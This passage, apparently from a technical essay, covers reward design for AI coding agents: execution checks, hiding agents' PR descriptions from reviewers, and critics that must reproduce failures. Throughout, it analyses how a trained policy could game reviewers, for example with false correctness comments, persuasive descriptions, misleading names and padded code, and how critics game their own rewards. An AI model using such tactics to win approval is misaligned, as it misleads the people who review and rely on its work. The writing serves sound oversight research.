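The comparison suggests that designers could broaden the execution check, so that T can come from either a test suite or a reviewer that operates the program and has to cite what it observed. Code that merely looks thorough is less likely to get a high score from such a reviewer, even if the final judgement is still a model's opinion.

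### What an execution check costs

Tests can't run until the repository has been built with the right versions of its dependencies. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that this takes about seven minutes of human work per issue, even with a model's help, and note that collections of real, executable issues had fewer than 5,000 entries when they wrote. Automation can ease the shortage. Jain and colleagues had already assembled more than 8,100 tasks by working from individual commits instead of reported issues and having a model write the missing problem statements and tests, but model-written tests need the kind of screening described above.

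Running the tests takes time at every training step. Xu and colleagues measured an average of about 50 seconds per patch, compared with less than one second for R4P. A step with 64 tasks and eight attempts at each therefore needs about seven hours of test time, which the designer has to spread over hundreds of containers running in parallel. Containers can crash under load, and a time limit that stops an endless loop may also fail a correct patch whose tests are slow. If the system records these failures as T = 0, the gate trains the agent as if its patches were wrong. Gagar instead leaves these attempts out of the group before computing any averages.

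Careful review is also slow. Gagar's first grader, Claude Opus 5, took about 2,000 seconds for each group of attempts. The team then trained its own grader, which cut this to about 600 seconds. The system also hides part of the delay by grading finished groups while the policy works on other tasks.

Some tasks have no usable test. Masud and colleagues list several, including code summaries, completions of fragments that don't run by themselves, and many security repairs, where the available tests reveal little about whether the vulnerability is fixed. The gate T has no natural value for these tasks, since setting it to 0 removes them from training and setting it to 1 restores the review-only reward and its incentives to persuade. A designer who wants to keep them can at least use the testable tasks to check the reviewer. Xu and colleagues propose comparing R4P's verdicts with real test results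 at intervals during training and updating the verifier where they disagree. This works only to the extent that the reviewer makes the same kinds of mistake on both sorts of task. A policy that can tell them apart may also learn to persuade the reviewer only when there is no usable test.

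## Hiding the agent's own description from the reviewer

When a task has no usable test, the reward comes entirely from the reviewer's verdict, and the description is the easiest thing for the agent to change. A designer can hide the description from the reviewer so that it can't affect the reward. The agent can still write one for later readers.

The update rule shows what this does to training. Suppose the agent finishes a patch p and then writes a description d. The probability of the whole attempt is π(p | x) · π(d | x, p), and the description contributes this term to the update:

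(r − r̄) · ∇ log π(d | x, p)

If the reviewer sees only the patch, the reward r is the same whatever the description d contains. The description's term in the policy gradient then averages to zero over all the descriptions the policy could write for that patch, because their probabilities always add up to 1, so making some more likely makes others less likely. The reward therefore doesn't train the policy to write persuasive descriptions or useful ones.

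Hiding the description from the reviewer still leaves noise in individual training updates. If a good patch happens to come with a boastful description, that update strengthens boasting, and other updates cancel this only on average. Excluding the description's tokens from the update removes this noise, but descriptions may still drift because the same parameters produce both the patch and the description.

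### Four designs

The simplest design shows the reviewer only the request and the diff, which is the line-by-line record of what the patch adds and removes. The request can stay because the agent didn't write it, and it tells the reviewer what the patch is for. The design must hide everything the agent wrote about the patch, including commit messages, the branch name and replies in the discussion. Leaks are easy to overlook. *Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review* (Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment at Google that hid authors' names from reviewers. Gaps in the tool revealed the author in 579 reviews, for instance through a design document linked from the description. If an agent files the issues it works on, it also wrote the request, so this design hides very little.

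Alternatively, the reviewer can record a verdict, then read the description and give a second one. Only the first verdict counts towards the reward, while the second can decide whether to merge. *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* (Le Goues, Brun and colleagues, 2017) discusses the merits of a similar practice at academic conferences, where authors' names are revealed partway through anonymous review. Comparing the two verdicts is useful for training because it measures the description's effect. Any rise in approval after reading the description is persuasion if hidden tests show the patch to be wrong, and the value of the explanation if the patch is correct. The reviewer must not be able to revise the first verdict, and a person who knows that an explanation is coming may not think very hard before giving the first verdict. A model reviewer can instead judge the patch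 in two separate sessions.

A large diff is hard to read without an overview, so a designer may replace the agent's description with one that a separate model writes from the diff. This model should stay fixed during training and never be rewarded for approvals. It can list what changed, but it can only guess why the agent chose one approach over another. It may also repeat claims from the agent's code comments in a neutral tone, which could make them more convincing than the original comments. Removing the comments from the model's copy of the diff prevents the most direct form of this repetition.

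The strictest replacement for a description is a set of machine-generated facts, such as build results, test logs and the number of lines changed. There is some evidence that a reviewer needs facts more than commentary. Jain and colleagues' test-free verifier did much worse without the agent's log, but only slightly worse without the agent's thoughts. Logs still contain the agent's words, because they print the names of tests it wrote and any message its code outputs. It is safer to report fixed fields, such as how many hidden tests passed, whether the build succeeded and which files changed. A task without tests may provide few such facts.

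These designs combine well. A reviewer who sees only the request, the diff and a few fixed fields can set the reward, and whoever decides whether to merge can read the agent's own description afterwards.

### How much descriptions sway people

Hiding the agent's description is worth doing only if descriptions affect reviewers' verdicts. Most of the evidence about human reviewers comes from records of past PRs, which show whether a PR was merged but not whether it was correct.

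*The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli, 2026) analysed about 80,000 PRs from 156 GitHub projects. It collected eight elements that guidelines recommend, such as the purpose of the change, and used a model to detect most of them in the descriptions. Few were strongly associated with the outcome. The odds of a merge were 12–20% higher when the description explained the code, and 64–72% higher when it asked for a particular kind of feedback. Stating the purpose made no significant difference. The data end in 2019, so people wrote most of the PRs, and those who ask for specific feedback may also be more careful programmers. But if the association is even partly causal, a policy could learn to ask for feedback without improving its code.

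*How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) compared the distinctive styles of five agents' descriptions across 33,596 PRs. Codex used the most headings and lists, and projects merged 82.6% of its PRs, compared with 43.0% for Copilot, which wrote long descriptions with many code blocks. This doesn't establish that formatting caused the difference, because the comparison covers only five agents, which work on different tasks in different repositories. The median Codex PR was also closed after 0.02 hours, little more than a minute, which left little time for formatting to persuade a reviewer. Cursor's descriptions were mostly plain text and drew the largest share of negative comments, yet it had the second-highest merge rate.

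*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code, with randomly assigned labels for the author's seniority and use of AI. Engineers rated code higher in quality, readability and security when the label named a senior author, so text that didn't describe the code changed how experienced reviewers judged it. The effect was small, about 0.15 on a standardised scale, and seniority didn't change how many comments reviewers left. Disclosing AI use in the commit message had no detectable effect, though some participants may not have noticed it.

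Reviewers may also punish bad descriptions. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) scored 23,247 PRs by agents for how well the description matched the diff. They flagged 406 (1.7%) as highly inconsistent, and projects accepted 28.3% of these, compared with 80.0% of the rest. Over half of the flagged PRs came from Copilot, and projects accepted almost none of those. Some were probably unfinished, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check for empty diffs and "work in progress" markers. Without Copilot, the per-agent figures imply acceptance rates of about 62% for flagged PRs and 82% for the rest, so the gap shrinks from 52 points to 20. The gap remained significant when Gong and colleagues controlled for the agent and the size of the change.

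That remaining gap is an argument against hiding descriptions. If reviewers notice false descriptions and reject the PRs, a reward based on their verdicts already encourages some honesty, and hiding the descriptions removes that incentive. Reviewers also lose a clue, because a described change that is missing from the diff may be a sign of a faulty patch. But the reward penalises only the false claims that reviewers catch, so over time it would also favour false claims that are harder to check.

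### How much claims sway models

Controlled tests are easier to run on model reviewers, and they show larger effects. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) removed all comments from 1,000 correct and 1,000 incorrect solutions to beginners' contest problems in five languages. They then made superficial changes that did not affect the code's behaviour, and asked six models whether each program was correct. Adding a comment that claimed the code was correct increased approval the most. The table shows the share of Python programs that each of four models approved without and with this comment.

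| Judge | Correct programs approved | Incorrect programs approved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7% → 92.2% | 36.9% → 49.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7% → 88.1% | 36.5% → 48.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2% → 82.8% | 19.3% → 34.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.0% → 83.3% | 16.5% → 41.9% |

The comment made all four judges approve more programs, both correct and incorrect. For Claude and Llama, which had been rejecting many correct programs, it even widened the gap between the approval rates for correct and incorrect programs, so it did not make them worse at telling the two apart. But it would still corrupt a reward. If 60% of a policy's programs are correct, adding the comment to all of them raises the mean reward under GPT-4o by about 0.09. The policy would have to repair about half of its faulty programs to gain as much without the comment.

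These judges are old, and contest programs are much simpler than patches to a repository. A later study, *Bias in the Loop* by Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), suggests that the weakness extends to other judges and to text outside the code. Judges chose the better of two candidates while the researchers changed only the prompt around the code, using cues such as the order of the candidates, appeals to authority and irrelevant material. Accuracy rose when a cue favoured the right candidate and often fell sharply when it favoured the wrong one. The accuracy of a GPT-based judge comparing generated tests fell from 77.5% to 62.5% when the prompt included a distraction. The paper recommends swapping the order of the candidates and reporting both a judge's accuracy and how much such cues affect its choices.

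In *Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review*, Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) found that models detected fewer vulnerabilities when the framing was misleading. Removing the metadata and instructing the reviewer restored detection in all interactive cases and 94% of autonomous ones.

Each of these three studies measured how models judge material that researchers had prepared. Training would push a policy toward whatever cue works best on its particular reviewer, in any text that the reviewer can still see.

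### Persuasion inside the code

Comments inside the programs misled Moon and colleagues' judges, so hiding the PR description would not have helped. Human reviewers are no safer, since code alone misled the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study. With the description hidden, a policy that still gains reward from persuasion can use comments, identifiers, test names and code structure to persuade the reviewer.

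When the agent's description is hidden, code comments are the most likely place for persuasion to move. Execution checks limit what a policy can do to the code itself, but a false comment doesn't make a test fail. False comments also do longer-lasting damage than false PR descriptions, because few people reread a description after the merge, while a comment stays in the file and may mislead the next programmer. If hiding descriptions only moves false claims into comments, it leaves the codebase worse off.

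A parser can automatically remove comments as well, but comments are part of what the agent delivers, and training won't reward good ones if no reviewer reads them. The designer can instead use two reviewers, one who judges correctness from a copy without comments and another who scores readability separately from the full version. For this to work, a high readability score must not be able to make up for a failed verdict on correctness.

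Names are harder to neutralise. Moon and colleagues replaced variable names with random 24-letter strings, which they thought might look either obscure or sophisticated, and the judges became more lenient in 80% of cases. Automatic renaming would therefore introduce its own bias, and it would also prevent the reviewer from judging the quality of the names. Test names are easier to remove because the reviewer can work from the inputs and expected results. A test called "handles all invalid dates" may contain only one date, so its name can mislead, and the reviewer loses little if a number replaces it.

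The structure of the code can also bias a judge. Moon and colleagues inserted functions that the program never called. Adding one function had mixed effects across models and languages, but adding eight raised the share of incorrect Python programs that Gemini 2.0 Flash approved from 36.5% to 53.4%. Gemini may have been responding to length rather than apparent complexity, since the programs became several times longer. Static analysis tools can find many unused functions, and a designer can have them removed before review, but these tools will not find a needless layer of abstraction that the program uses. A model can also learn through training alone to write longer code because the judge favors it, as happened in the Qwen Team's web-page experiment.

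Asking the judge to write test cases before deciding helps only a little. When Moon and colleagues tried this with Gemini, the comment claiming correctness raised false approvals by 6.7 percentage points instead of 11.7. But Gemini also became stricter with unaltered code, approving 63.8% of correct programs instead of 79.7%, and its overall accuracy fell from 71.6% to about 67%. Gemini only reasoned about the test cases, whereas a reviewer that can run the code has evidence that comments and names cannot change.

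Hiding the description can still be worthwhile when the agent moves some of its persuasion into the code, because a diff has only a few places for claims and a designer can strip or check them, whereas a PR body can claim anything at any length. The reduction in false approvals depends on the reviewer. The designer can estimate it before training by showing the reviewer the same incorrect patches with and without each kind of text.

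### What reviewers lose

Some correct patches look wrong until someone explains them. Suppose an online shop shows outdated prices, and the agent fixes the bug by deleting a cache. A reviewer who sees only the diff may think the agent has carelessly slowed the site down. The agent could explain in its description that another layer already caches the same data. Without that explanation, the reviewer has to find the other layer or reject a good patch. A policy trained on many such rejections would learn to prefer conventional fixes, even where an unusual one is better.

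The developers Pirouzkhah and colleagues surveyed would expect this loss. Of the 57 respondents, 60% considered descriptions very or extremely important. Respondents most consistently valued the purpose of a change, the reason for it and links to related issues. In training, the request usually includes all three. Hiding the description removes the agent's explanation of how it solved the problem, which respondents rated as moderately important. Hiding it should therefore do less harm in training than in everyday development, provided the requests are clear.

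The Google experiment shows how people cope with missing information, though it withheld much less than hiding the agent's description would. A browser extension hid authors' names from 300 engineers during 5,217 reviews, while a control group reviewed as usual. Reviewing time rose in both groups, and the increases did not differ significantly. Engineers rolled back anonymously reviewed changes no more often than changes from the weeks before and after. However, 36% of participants felt that anonymity had slowed their reviews, while 5% thought it had sped them up.

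The study understates how much hiding descriptions would disrupt review, for two reasons. Reviewers correctly guessed the author in 77% of ordinary reviews, usually from the part of the codebase or the nature of the change, so the extension often failed to hide the author's identity. (In the anonymous conference reviews that Le Goues and colleagues studied, 74–90% contained no correct guess.) More importantly, the descriptions remained visible, and authors could still contact reviewers, often to introduce a change or give background. An agent in training usually has no other way to give the reviewer this information.

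Suppose that, in the running example of 100 patches, hiding descriptions keeps the false approval rate at 30%, but the reviewer approves only 80% of correct patches instead of 90%. The mean reward falls to 0.60, but repairing a faulty patch adds 0.5 to the expected reward. With visible descriptions, a repair added only 0.4 once the policy had learned to persuade the reviewer. Hiding descriptions therefore gives the policy a stronger incentive to be correct here, as long as it lowers the approval rate for correct patches by less than 20 percentage points. If descriptions barely affect false approvals, even a small drop in that rate weakens the incentive.

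Google's extension had a button that revealed the author, and reviewers used it in under 1% of the reviews with reports. The most common clear reason was a lack of context. Murphy-Hill and colleagues recommend offering this option, and a training system could similarly let reviewers open the agent's description. If the system discards every review in which someone does so, a policy can escape rejection by writing patches that nobody understands. Basing the reward on the verdict from before the reveal avoids this. The designer can then examine patches where the description reversed a rejection and hidden tests confirm that the code is right, because these show what information the reviewer lacked. Often the reviewer will need a clearer request or access to more of the repository.

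### Rewarding the description on its own

Programmers who use the agent will read its descriptions, even if the training reviewer never did. To keep them useful, a designer can give the description a reward that depends on its accuracy and keep that reward away from the patch. For one finished patch, the policy writes several descriptions. A checker compares each with the diff and gives it a score D, and the update becomes

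λ · (Dⱼ − D̄) · ∇ log π(dⱼ | x, p)

where dⱼ is one of the descriptions, D̄ is their average score and λ sets the strength of this part of training. Because all the descriptions concern the same patch, the comparison cannot favour patches that are easy to describe. The designer applies this update only to the words of the description, and the approval reward only to the work on the patch.

The checker needs a definition of accuracy. *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (2025), a benchmark for detecting commit messages that don't match their code, includes a prompt with five suitable questions: whether the message describes the actual changes, whether the parts it mentions were modified, whether it conveys the scope correctly, whether it omits anything important and whether it says anything false or misleading. Gong and colleagues classified 432 partly or wholly mismatched PRs by hand. The most common fault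 was claiming a change that the agent hadn't made (45.4%), followed by understating the scope (22.0%) and generic or unfinished text (18.8%).

Checking a description for omissions matters because a vague one can easily be accurate. "Update the parser" is true of almost any change to a parser. One way to test for omissions is to give a second model the description without the diff, ask it which behaviour has changed, and compare its answer with what the diff does. A description that leaves out a deleted permission check would then lose reward even if every sentence in it is true.

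Simple automatic measures would make poor rewards. Gong and colleagues combined three signals: whether the length of the description suits the size of the change, whether the file types it mentions were modified, and whether its wording fits the type of task. On 600 hand-labelled PRs, this score found 55% of the seriously misleading descriptions, and about a quarter of its flags were false. That was accurate enough to estimate how common the problem is, but a policy trained on the score could raise it by adjusting the description's length and mentioning the right file types. A measure of similarity between text and code did far worse, with 92% of its flags false. The team has released the hand-labelled PRs, which would be a reasonable set for testing a model-based checker before training against it.

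Most descriptions by current agents may need little correction. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found them generally consistent with their diffs and suggests flagging unusually poor matches. A small λ may therefore be enough to keep them consistent. A false comment in the code can appear to confirm the same false claim in the description, so the checker should compare the description with a copy of the diff that has no comments, then check the comments against that copy too. Claims about things no diff contains, such as whether the agent ran the full test suite, need other evidence.

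Separate rewards also encourage the agent to admit faults. If the reviewer reads the description, a sentence such as "this does not handle empty files" may lead it to reject the patch, so training discourages such admissions. Hiding the description from the reviewer removes that penalty, and a checker that looks for important omissions will reward the admission. The people who later decide whether to merge the patch then get a warning that the agent would otherwise have learned to leave out.

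## Critics that look for faults in a patch

An agent's honest description of its patch can warn a reviewer only about faults the agent noticed. A critic examines the patch separately, so it can find faults the agent missed or didn't mention. It is most useful when it supplies a reproduced failure, meaning an input or test on which the patch goes wrong. The reviewer can then run that test instead of weighing one model's opinion against another's.

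### Three training loops

A critic can advise a human reviewer, replace the reviewer, or train as the agent's opponent.

When the critic advises a human reviewer, it examines the agent's patch and lists suspected faults. The reviewer reads the patch and the list, then gives the verdict that becomes the agent's reward. The critic affects the reward only by influencing that verdict. Developers train the critic separately, for instance on code with known bugs or on people's ratings of its comments.

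When the critic's verdict is itself the reward, training has two stages. Developers first collect programs whose correctness they know, usually from hidden tests, and reward the critic for judging them correctly. Then they freeze the critic and train the agent on its verdicts, so people never see most of the patches. Execution-free reward models such as SWE-RM work this way, but a critic may also run the code.

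A critic can be trained alongside the agent as its opponent. At each step, the agent writes several solutions, the critic reads them and writes tests meant to break them, and a sandbox runs the tests. The agent earns reward for tests its solutions pass, and the critic earns reward for valid tests they fail. Both models then update, so the critic can adapt when the agent's mistakes change. Something outside the two models has to decide which tests are valid, because otherwise the critic could earn reward by writing tests that expect wrong answers.

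### What a reproduced failure is worth

In the running example, 40 of 100 patches are incorrect, and persuasion has raised the false approval rate to 50%. Suppose a critic now supplies a reproduced failure for 60% of the incorrect patches, and the reviewer approves only 5% of those. That accounts for 24 patches and about one false approval. The reviewer still approves half of the other 16, so roughly 9 of the 40 get through. In symbols, the new false approval rate is

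f′ = s·e + (1 − s)·f = 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.23

where s is the share of incorrect patches with a reproduced failure, e is the reviewer's approval rate for those, and f is the approval rate for the rest. False approvals fall from 50% to 23%. Repairing a faulty patch now adds 0.9 − 0.23 = 0.67 to the expected reward, compared with 0.4 before.

This is somewhat optimistic, because the faults a critic misses are probably subtle ones that the reviewer misses too. If the reviewer approved 80% of the remaining incorrect patches, the false approval rate would be 35%. If the reviewer approved all of them, it would be 43%, which is still an improvement. A fall in s is the greater danger, since training favours whatever faults the critic doesn't find. If s dropped to 20% while the reviewer approved 80% of the rest, 65% of incorrect patches would be approved, more than without a critic.

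### From CriticGPT to a deployed reviewer

OpenAI published two early versions of these ideas in 2024. One was CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained on programs into which people had inserted bugs. It wrote critiques of code for the people who rate a model's answers. The other, prover-verifier games, used school mathematics and aimed for solutions that people could check more easily. A "prover" learned to write solutions that convinced a smaller "verifier", and was sometimes rewarded for convincing it of wrong answers. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

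OpenAI's later code reviewer has to work on whole repositories. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, write that CriticGPT shaped their methods but was built for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for deployment. They trained the new reviewer as part of two coding models, GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Most earlier tools had seen only the diff and perhaps a few surrounding lines, which is fast but hides how a change affects code elsewhere. To compare approaches, engineers judged review comments on recent commits to popular open-source projects. GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it had the full repository and could run code, and training specifically for review improved the results further.

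The team tuned the deployed reviewer for precision (the share of its comments that are right) and accepted somewhat lower recall (the share of real faults it finds), because developers stop using a noisy tool. They want a comment to appear only if it has a positive expected value:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose missing a real bug wastes an hour, checking a comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another twenty. The reviewer should then comment when its estimated probability of a real bug is above 37.5%. If false alarms also make developers ignore later comments, so that each effectively wastes an hour instead of twenty minutes, the threshold rises to about 58%.

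Trębacz and colleagues want the opposite balance in training, where they say a reward model can be over-sensitive and should catch as many mistakes as possible. The reward model can also use information about the task that a deployed reviewer lacks. They therefore treat the two as separate systems. They warn that an agent optimised too strongly against one verifier may become overly cautious or stylised. But over-sensitivity also has a drawback in training, because each wrongly rejected patch weakens the incentive to be correct.

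OpenAI released the reviewer to one team, then to the whole company, and then to outside users. By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 external PRs a day. Authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments, and over 80% of reactions to comments were positive. It commented on 36% of PRs written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% for human-written PRs. These figures show that developers find the comments worth acting on. They don't measure the share of faults the reviewer misses, and they come from a tool that advises people, so they can't predict how an agent would behave after thousands of steps of training against the reviewer.

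### Paying a critic for counterexamples

*Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how to train a critic. Its critic, Arbiter, is a 35-billion-parameter model that judges solutions to programming contests. Arbiter receives the problem statement and one program, and can write and run its own tests in a sandbox, but it has no access to the official tests or a reference solution. It then submits a verdict, a written diagnosis and, if it detects a possible fault, a short script that generates an input meant to break the program. A separate judging system checks that the input obeys the problem's rules and runs the program on it.

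The team's training set held 20,000 programs, of which 15% were correct. Nearly half of the incorrect ones scored between 76 and 99 out of 100 on the official tests, so their faults were probably subtle. A trial run rewarded the critic only for correct verdicts. The reward rose during training, but accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%. The critic's average number of tool calls fell from 4.9 per program to below one, and the share of attempts that used no tools rose from 45% to above 70%. A critic that rejected every program would be correct on 85% of this training set, and the critic seems to have moved towards that shortcut.

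Deng and colleagues then tied most of the reward for a rejection to evidence:

| What the critic achieves on an incorrect program | Reward |
|---|---|
| Rejects it | 0.05 |
| Supplies an input generator that runs | 0.05 |
| Produces a legal input | 0.10 |
| The program fails on that input | 0.75 |
| Names the right type of failure | 0.05 |
| Total | 1.00 |

Correctly accepting a program also earns 1.00. The small rewards give the critic something to learn from before it can find real failures. Under this scheme, a critic that rejects every program in the training set and attaches a harmless input earns less than 0.2 on average, compared with 0.85 under the verdict-only reward. The critic earns nothing for a correct written diagnosis and loses 0.05 if the diagnosis is longer than 1,000 tokens, so writing more persuasively doesn't increase its reward. It earns an extra 0.10 for breaking a program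 that had passed the official tests.

With access to tools, the model broke 40.6% of the incorrect programs across two benchmarks before training and 62.7% after, close to the 60% in the worked example. Its verdict accuracy on USACO-Judge, a benchmark of 900 contest programs by people and models, rose from 71.4% to 87.4%. Arbiter also broke 50.7% of 1,046 programs that had passed their contest's standard tests before another user found an input that broke them, up from 31.5% before training. This is perhaps the most useful result, because it means a critic like this could catch some of the incorrect patches that pass a test gate.

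For example, Arbiter found a fault in a program that had full marks on the official tests. The program contained a loop whose running time grew with the square of the size of a group of identical cows. After random testing found no wrong answers, Arbiter identified the loop and put all 200,000 cows into one group, which pushed the program past its time limit.

A counterexample can prove that a program is wrong, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the program is correct, so the critic can still guess "accepted" without evidence. The average reward for this guess depends on the share of correct programs in the training set. When 15% are correct, accepting everything earns 0.15 on average. If a designer trained a critic on the patches in the running example, where 60% are correct, the same policy would earn 0.60, and more as the agent improved. Deng and colleagues tested a penalty of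 0.5 for each false acceptance. On the harder USACO problems, the share of accepted programs that were correct rose from 77.8% to 81.0%, but the share of correct programs that the critic accepted fell from 76.7% to 62.9%. They left the penalty out of the final version.

Even without the penalty, Arbiter is strict. Its reported precision and recall on those harder problems imply that it accepts about 7% of incorrect programs and fails to accept about a third of correct ones. An agent trained on its verdicts would lose a lot of deserved reward. But nobody trained an agent against Arbiter in this study, so the 7% is for programs that weren't optimised to get past it.

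Applying the scheme to patches would also be harder. A contest problem defines exactly which inputs are legal, and the team had to write rule-checking programs for all 39 USACO problems. In a repository, it is often unclear whether a function should handle an empty file or a negative date. For training tasks taken from real projects, a designer could require the critic's test to pass on the original developer's fix and fail on the agent's patch. This would sometimes penalize a correct patch that differs from the developer's fix in behavior the task didn't specify.

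### Training the coder and the test writer against each other

*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains a coder and a test writer at the same time on function-level problems. At each step, the coder writes several solutions to a problem. The test writer reads each solution and writes sets of five tests, each with an input and an expected result. The system runs every test on a reference solution, discards tests that crash or duplicate others, and corrects wrong expected results. It then runs the coder's solutions on the remaining tests.

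The coder's reward is the share of tests it passes, averaged over the new tests and a "mistake book" of tests that earlier solutions to the same problem failed. The mistake book stops the coder from forgetting old lessons while it fends off the latest attack. The test writer's reward, when the mistake book has entries, is

α · (share of valid tests) + (1 − α) · ½ (P_old − P_new + 1)

where P_old and P_new are the coder's pass rates on old and new tests. The test writer therefore gains by finding failures that the old tests missed. The team set α to 0.5. With α at 1 the test writer settled on trivial tests, and with α at 0 its training became unstable.

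Wang and colleagues used separate models for the coder and the test writer because a single model, rewarded both for writing tests and for passing them, could collect both rewards by writing easy tests. Earlier self-play systems avoided this by hiding the code from the test writer, but the test writer then produced generic tests. When the team hid the code in their own system, the smallest coder's average score on three benchmarks dropped from 56.95% to 55.00%.

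Coders of three sizes scored only 0.35 to 1.0 points higher than the same models trained on human-written tests. The method may be more valuable for finding faults that those tests miss. One solution to a problem about triples of numbers passed all the human-written tests but mishandled duplicates. The test writer eventually learned to expose the bug by producing lists full of repeated numbers.

Related systems differ mainly in how they keep the generated tests reliable. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) rewards a test only if the reference solution passes it and one particular wrong program fails it, including by crashing or running too long. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) relies on ground-truth tests instead, and warns that rewarding tests that all correct programs pass would encourage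 trivial ones. In *ATGen* (2025), a code generator searches for programs that pass the test writer's current tests but fail the ground-truth suite, so the test writer is continually given bugs it cannot yet detect. UTRL also trains two models against each other. According to *RM-RF* (2026), UTRL's three-billion-parameter test writer outperformed GPT-4.1, though *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a survey, notes that UTRL still depends on reference programs.

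*ACE* (2026) does not use a reference. One model alternates between solving problems and proposing difficult inputs without expected outputs, and the system selects solutions purely by how they behave when run. This takes fewer resources, but it cannot show that a selected solution gives the right answer. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) applies self-play to whole repositories. One role breaks the code and weakens the tests that would have revealed the damage. Because the faults are known, this method could supply realistic faulty patches for training critics.

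### Invented faults

Rewarding a critic for finding faults also encourages it to report faults that don't exist. Code-A1 uses a reference solution to filter out incorrect tests, and this filter matters more than the headline results suggest. On a benchmark of test writing, only about 37% of the tests from the largest trained test writer were correct. Without the filter, the coder would lose reward when its correct code failed incorrect tests.

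Telling a critic to look harder has a similar drawback. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha et al., 2026) collected 174 real PRs that had introduced a bug someone later fixed. A GPT-5.2 reviewer that read each diff and description once found 27.0% of the bugs and made about five useful comments for each useless one. When the prompt told it to search again for anything it had missed, it found 32.8%, but the ratio fell to about two to one. GPT-5-mini also found more bugs when told to search again, but it made more useless comments than useful ones. Neither reviewer could explore the repository, and another model graded the comments. Still, if the critic in the running example did about as well, reproducing failures for a third of the incorrect patches instead of 60%, it would lower false approvals only to about 35%.

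Developers' reactions are a poor way to identify invented faults. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, a widely used review agent, and developers' replies to them. Developers rejected 56.3% of the comments, accepted 36.4% and discussed the rest with colleagues. But 42.0% of the rejected comments were valid suggestions that the developer didn't want. In one case, CodeRabbit asked for error handling in a prototype whose author had left it out on purpose. Another 43.3% of the rejected comments were false alarms, or about 24% of all comments studied. The remainder were redundant or outside the PR's scope.

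Even the false alarms were identified largely from what developers said, because a model sorted the rejections by reading the replies and nobody reran the code. Developers can be wrong when they reject a comment. Trębacz (2025), in a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describes dismissing comments on her own code and finding, after an hour of investigation, that the reviewer had been right. The sample also covers only the comments that received a reply, about 9% of CodeRabbit's total, and developers may treat the others differently.

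These results are evidence against rewarding a critic when developers accept its comments. The critic could learn to game approval, as a coding agent can, by raising safe, agreeable points and phrasing doubtful ones convincingly. Rewarding it for reproducing a failure avoids most of this problem because reproduction doesn't depend on anyone's agreement. When Arbiter gave a counterexample with its diagnosis, the counterexample worked for 71.6% of the diagnoses that human experts judged correct, but for only 10.3% of those they judged incorrect or vacuous.

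### Faults that both models miss

A critic may misread a task in the same way as the agent and pass a faulty patch. The agent's own tests often reflect the same misreading. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), 50 of the 229 initial patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that passed model-generated tests (22%) failed the benchmark's hidden evaluation, as did 58 of 176 (33%) for GPT-4o. Not all of these failures come from a shared misreading, since generated tests can also cover too little.

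OpenAI's coder and reviewer are the same underlying model given different tasks, so they might share many blind spots. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer is about equally effective on code written by Codex and code written by humans. However, when they reduced its thinking time, its detection of known bugs fell more on model-written code than on human-written code. Shared blind spots could explain this, or the bugs in the model's code may be harder to find.

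Arbiter's results, by contrast, suggest that the agent's skill may matter more than whether it is related to the critic. Arbiter is based on a Qwen model, but when it guided other models' revisions, it wrongly accepted only 2.7% of that model's incorrect programs, compared with 9.7% of GPT-OSS-120B's. GPT-OSS-120B solved more of the problems, so its remaining mistakes were probably subtler. In a separate experiment with two Qwen solvers, Arbiter also accepted a larger share of the larger solver's incorrect programs, 6.3% against 3.6%. A critic's error rate early in training is therefore likely to understate the rate later on, once the agent has improved.

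*LLM-Based Test Generation* recommends freezing the test writer, then evaluating it on new tasks, errors from independent sources and code by other model families. If a critic is used as a reward, its designer would also want to evaluate it on fresh patches from the current agent, using hidden tests or an expert audit to find the faults it missed.

### Critics open to persuasion

A critic that only reads code can be swayed by comments and names, as Moon and colleagues' judges were, even when the agent's description is withheld. *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) tested whether training makes critics more resistant. Its critics had to pick the one correct program from two to five options without running any code, and guessing would succeed about 32% of the time. The critics were trained on easy comparisons, where the wrong programs failed at least half of their tests. The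 researchers then altered programs from similar comparisons to make the wrong ones look better and the right ones look worse.

| Size of critic (parameters) | Ordinary programs | Altered appearance | Nearly correct rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 49.6% | 41.0% | 40.7% |
| 7 billion | 74.8% | 65.0% | 53.1% |
| 14 billion | 88.0% | 83.7% | 66.8% |

The changes in appearance lowered the largest critic's score by only about four points. It needed to reason at length, though, and limiting it to a quarter as many tokens during training lowered its score from 73.2% to 58.1%. The longer reasoning required about four times as much compute per training step.

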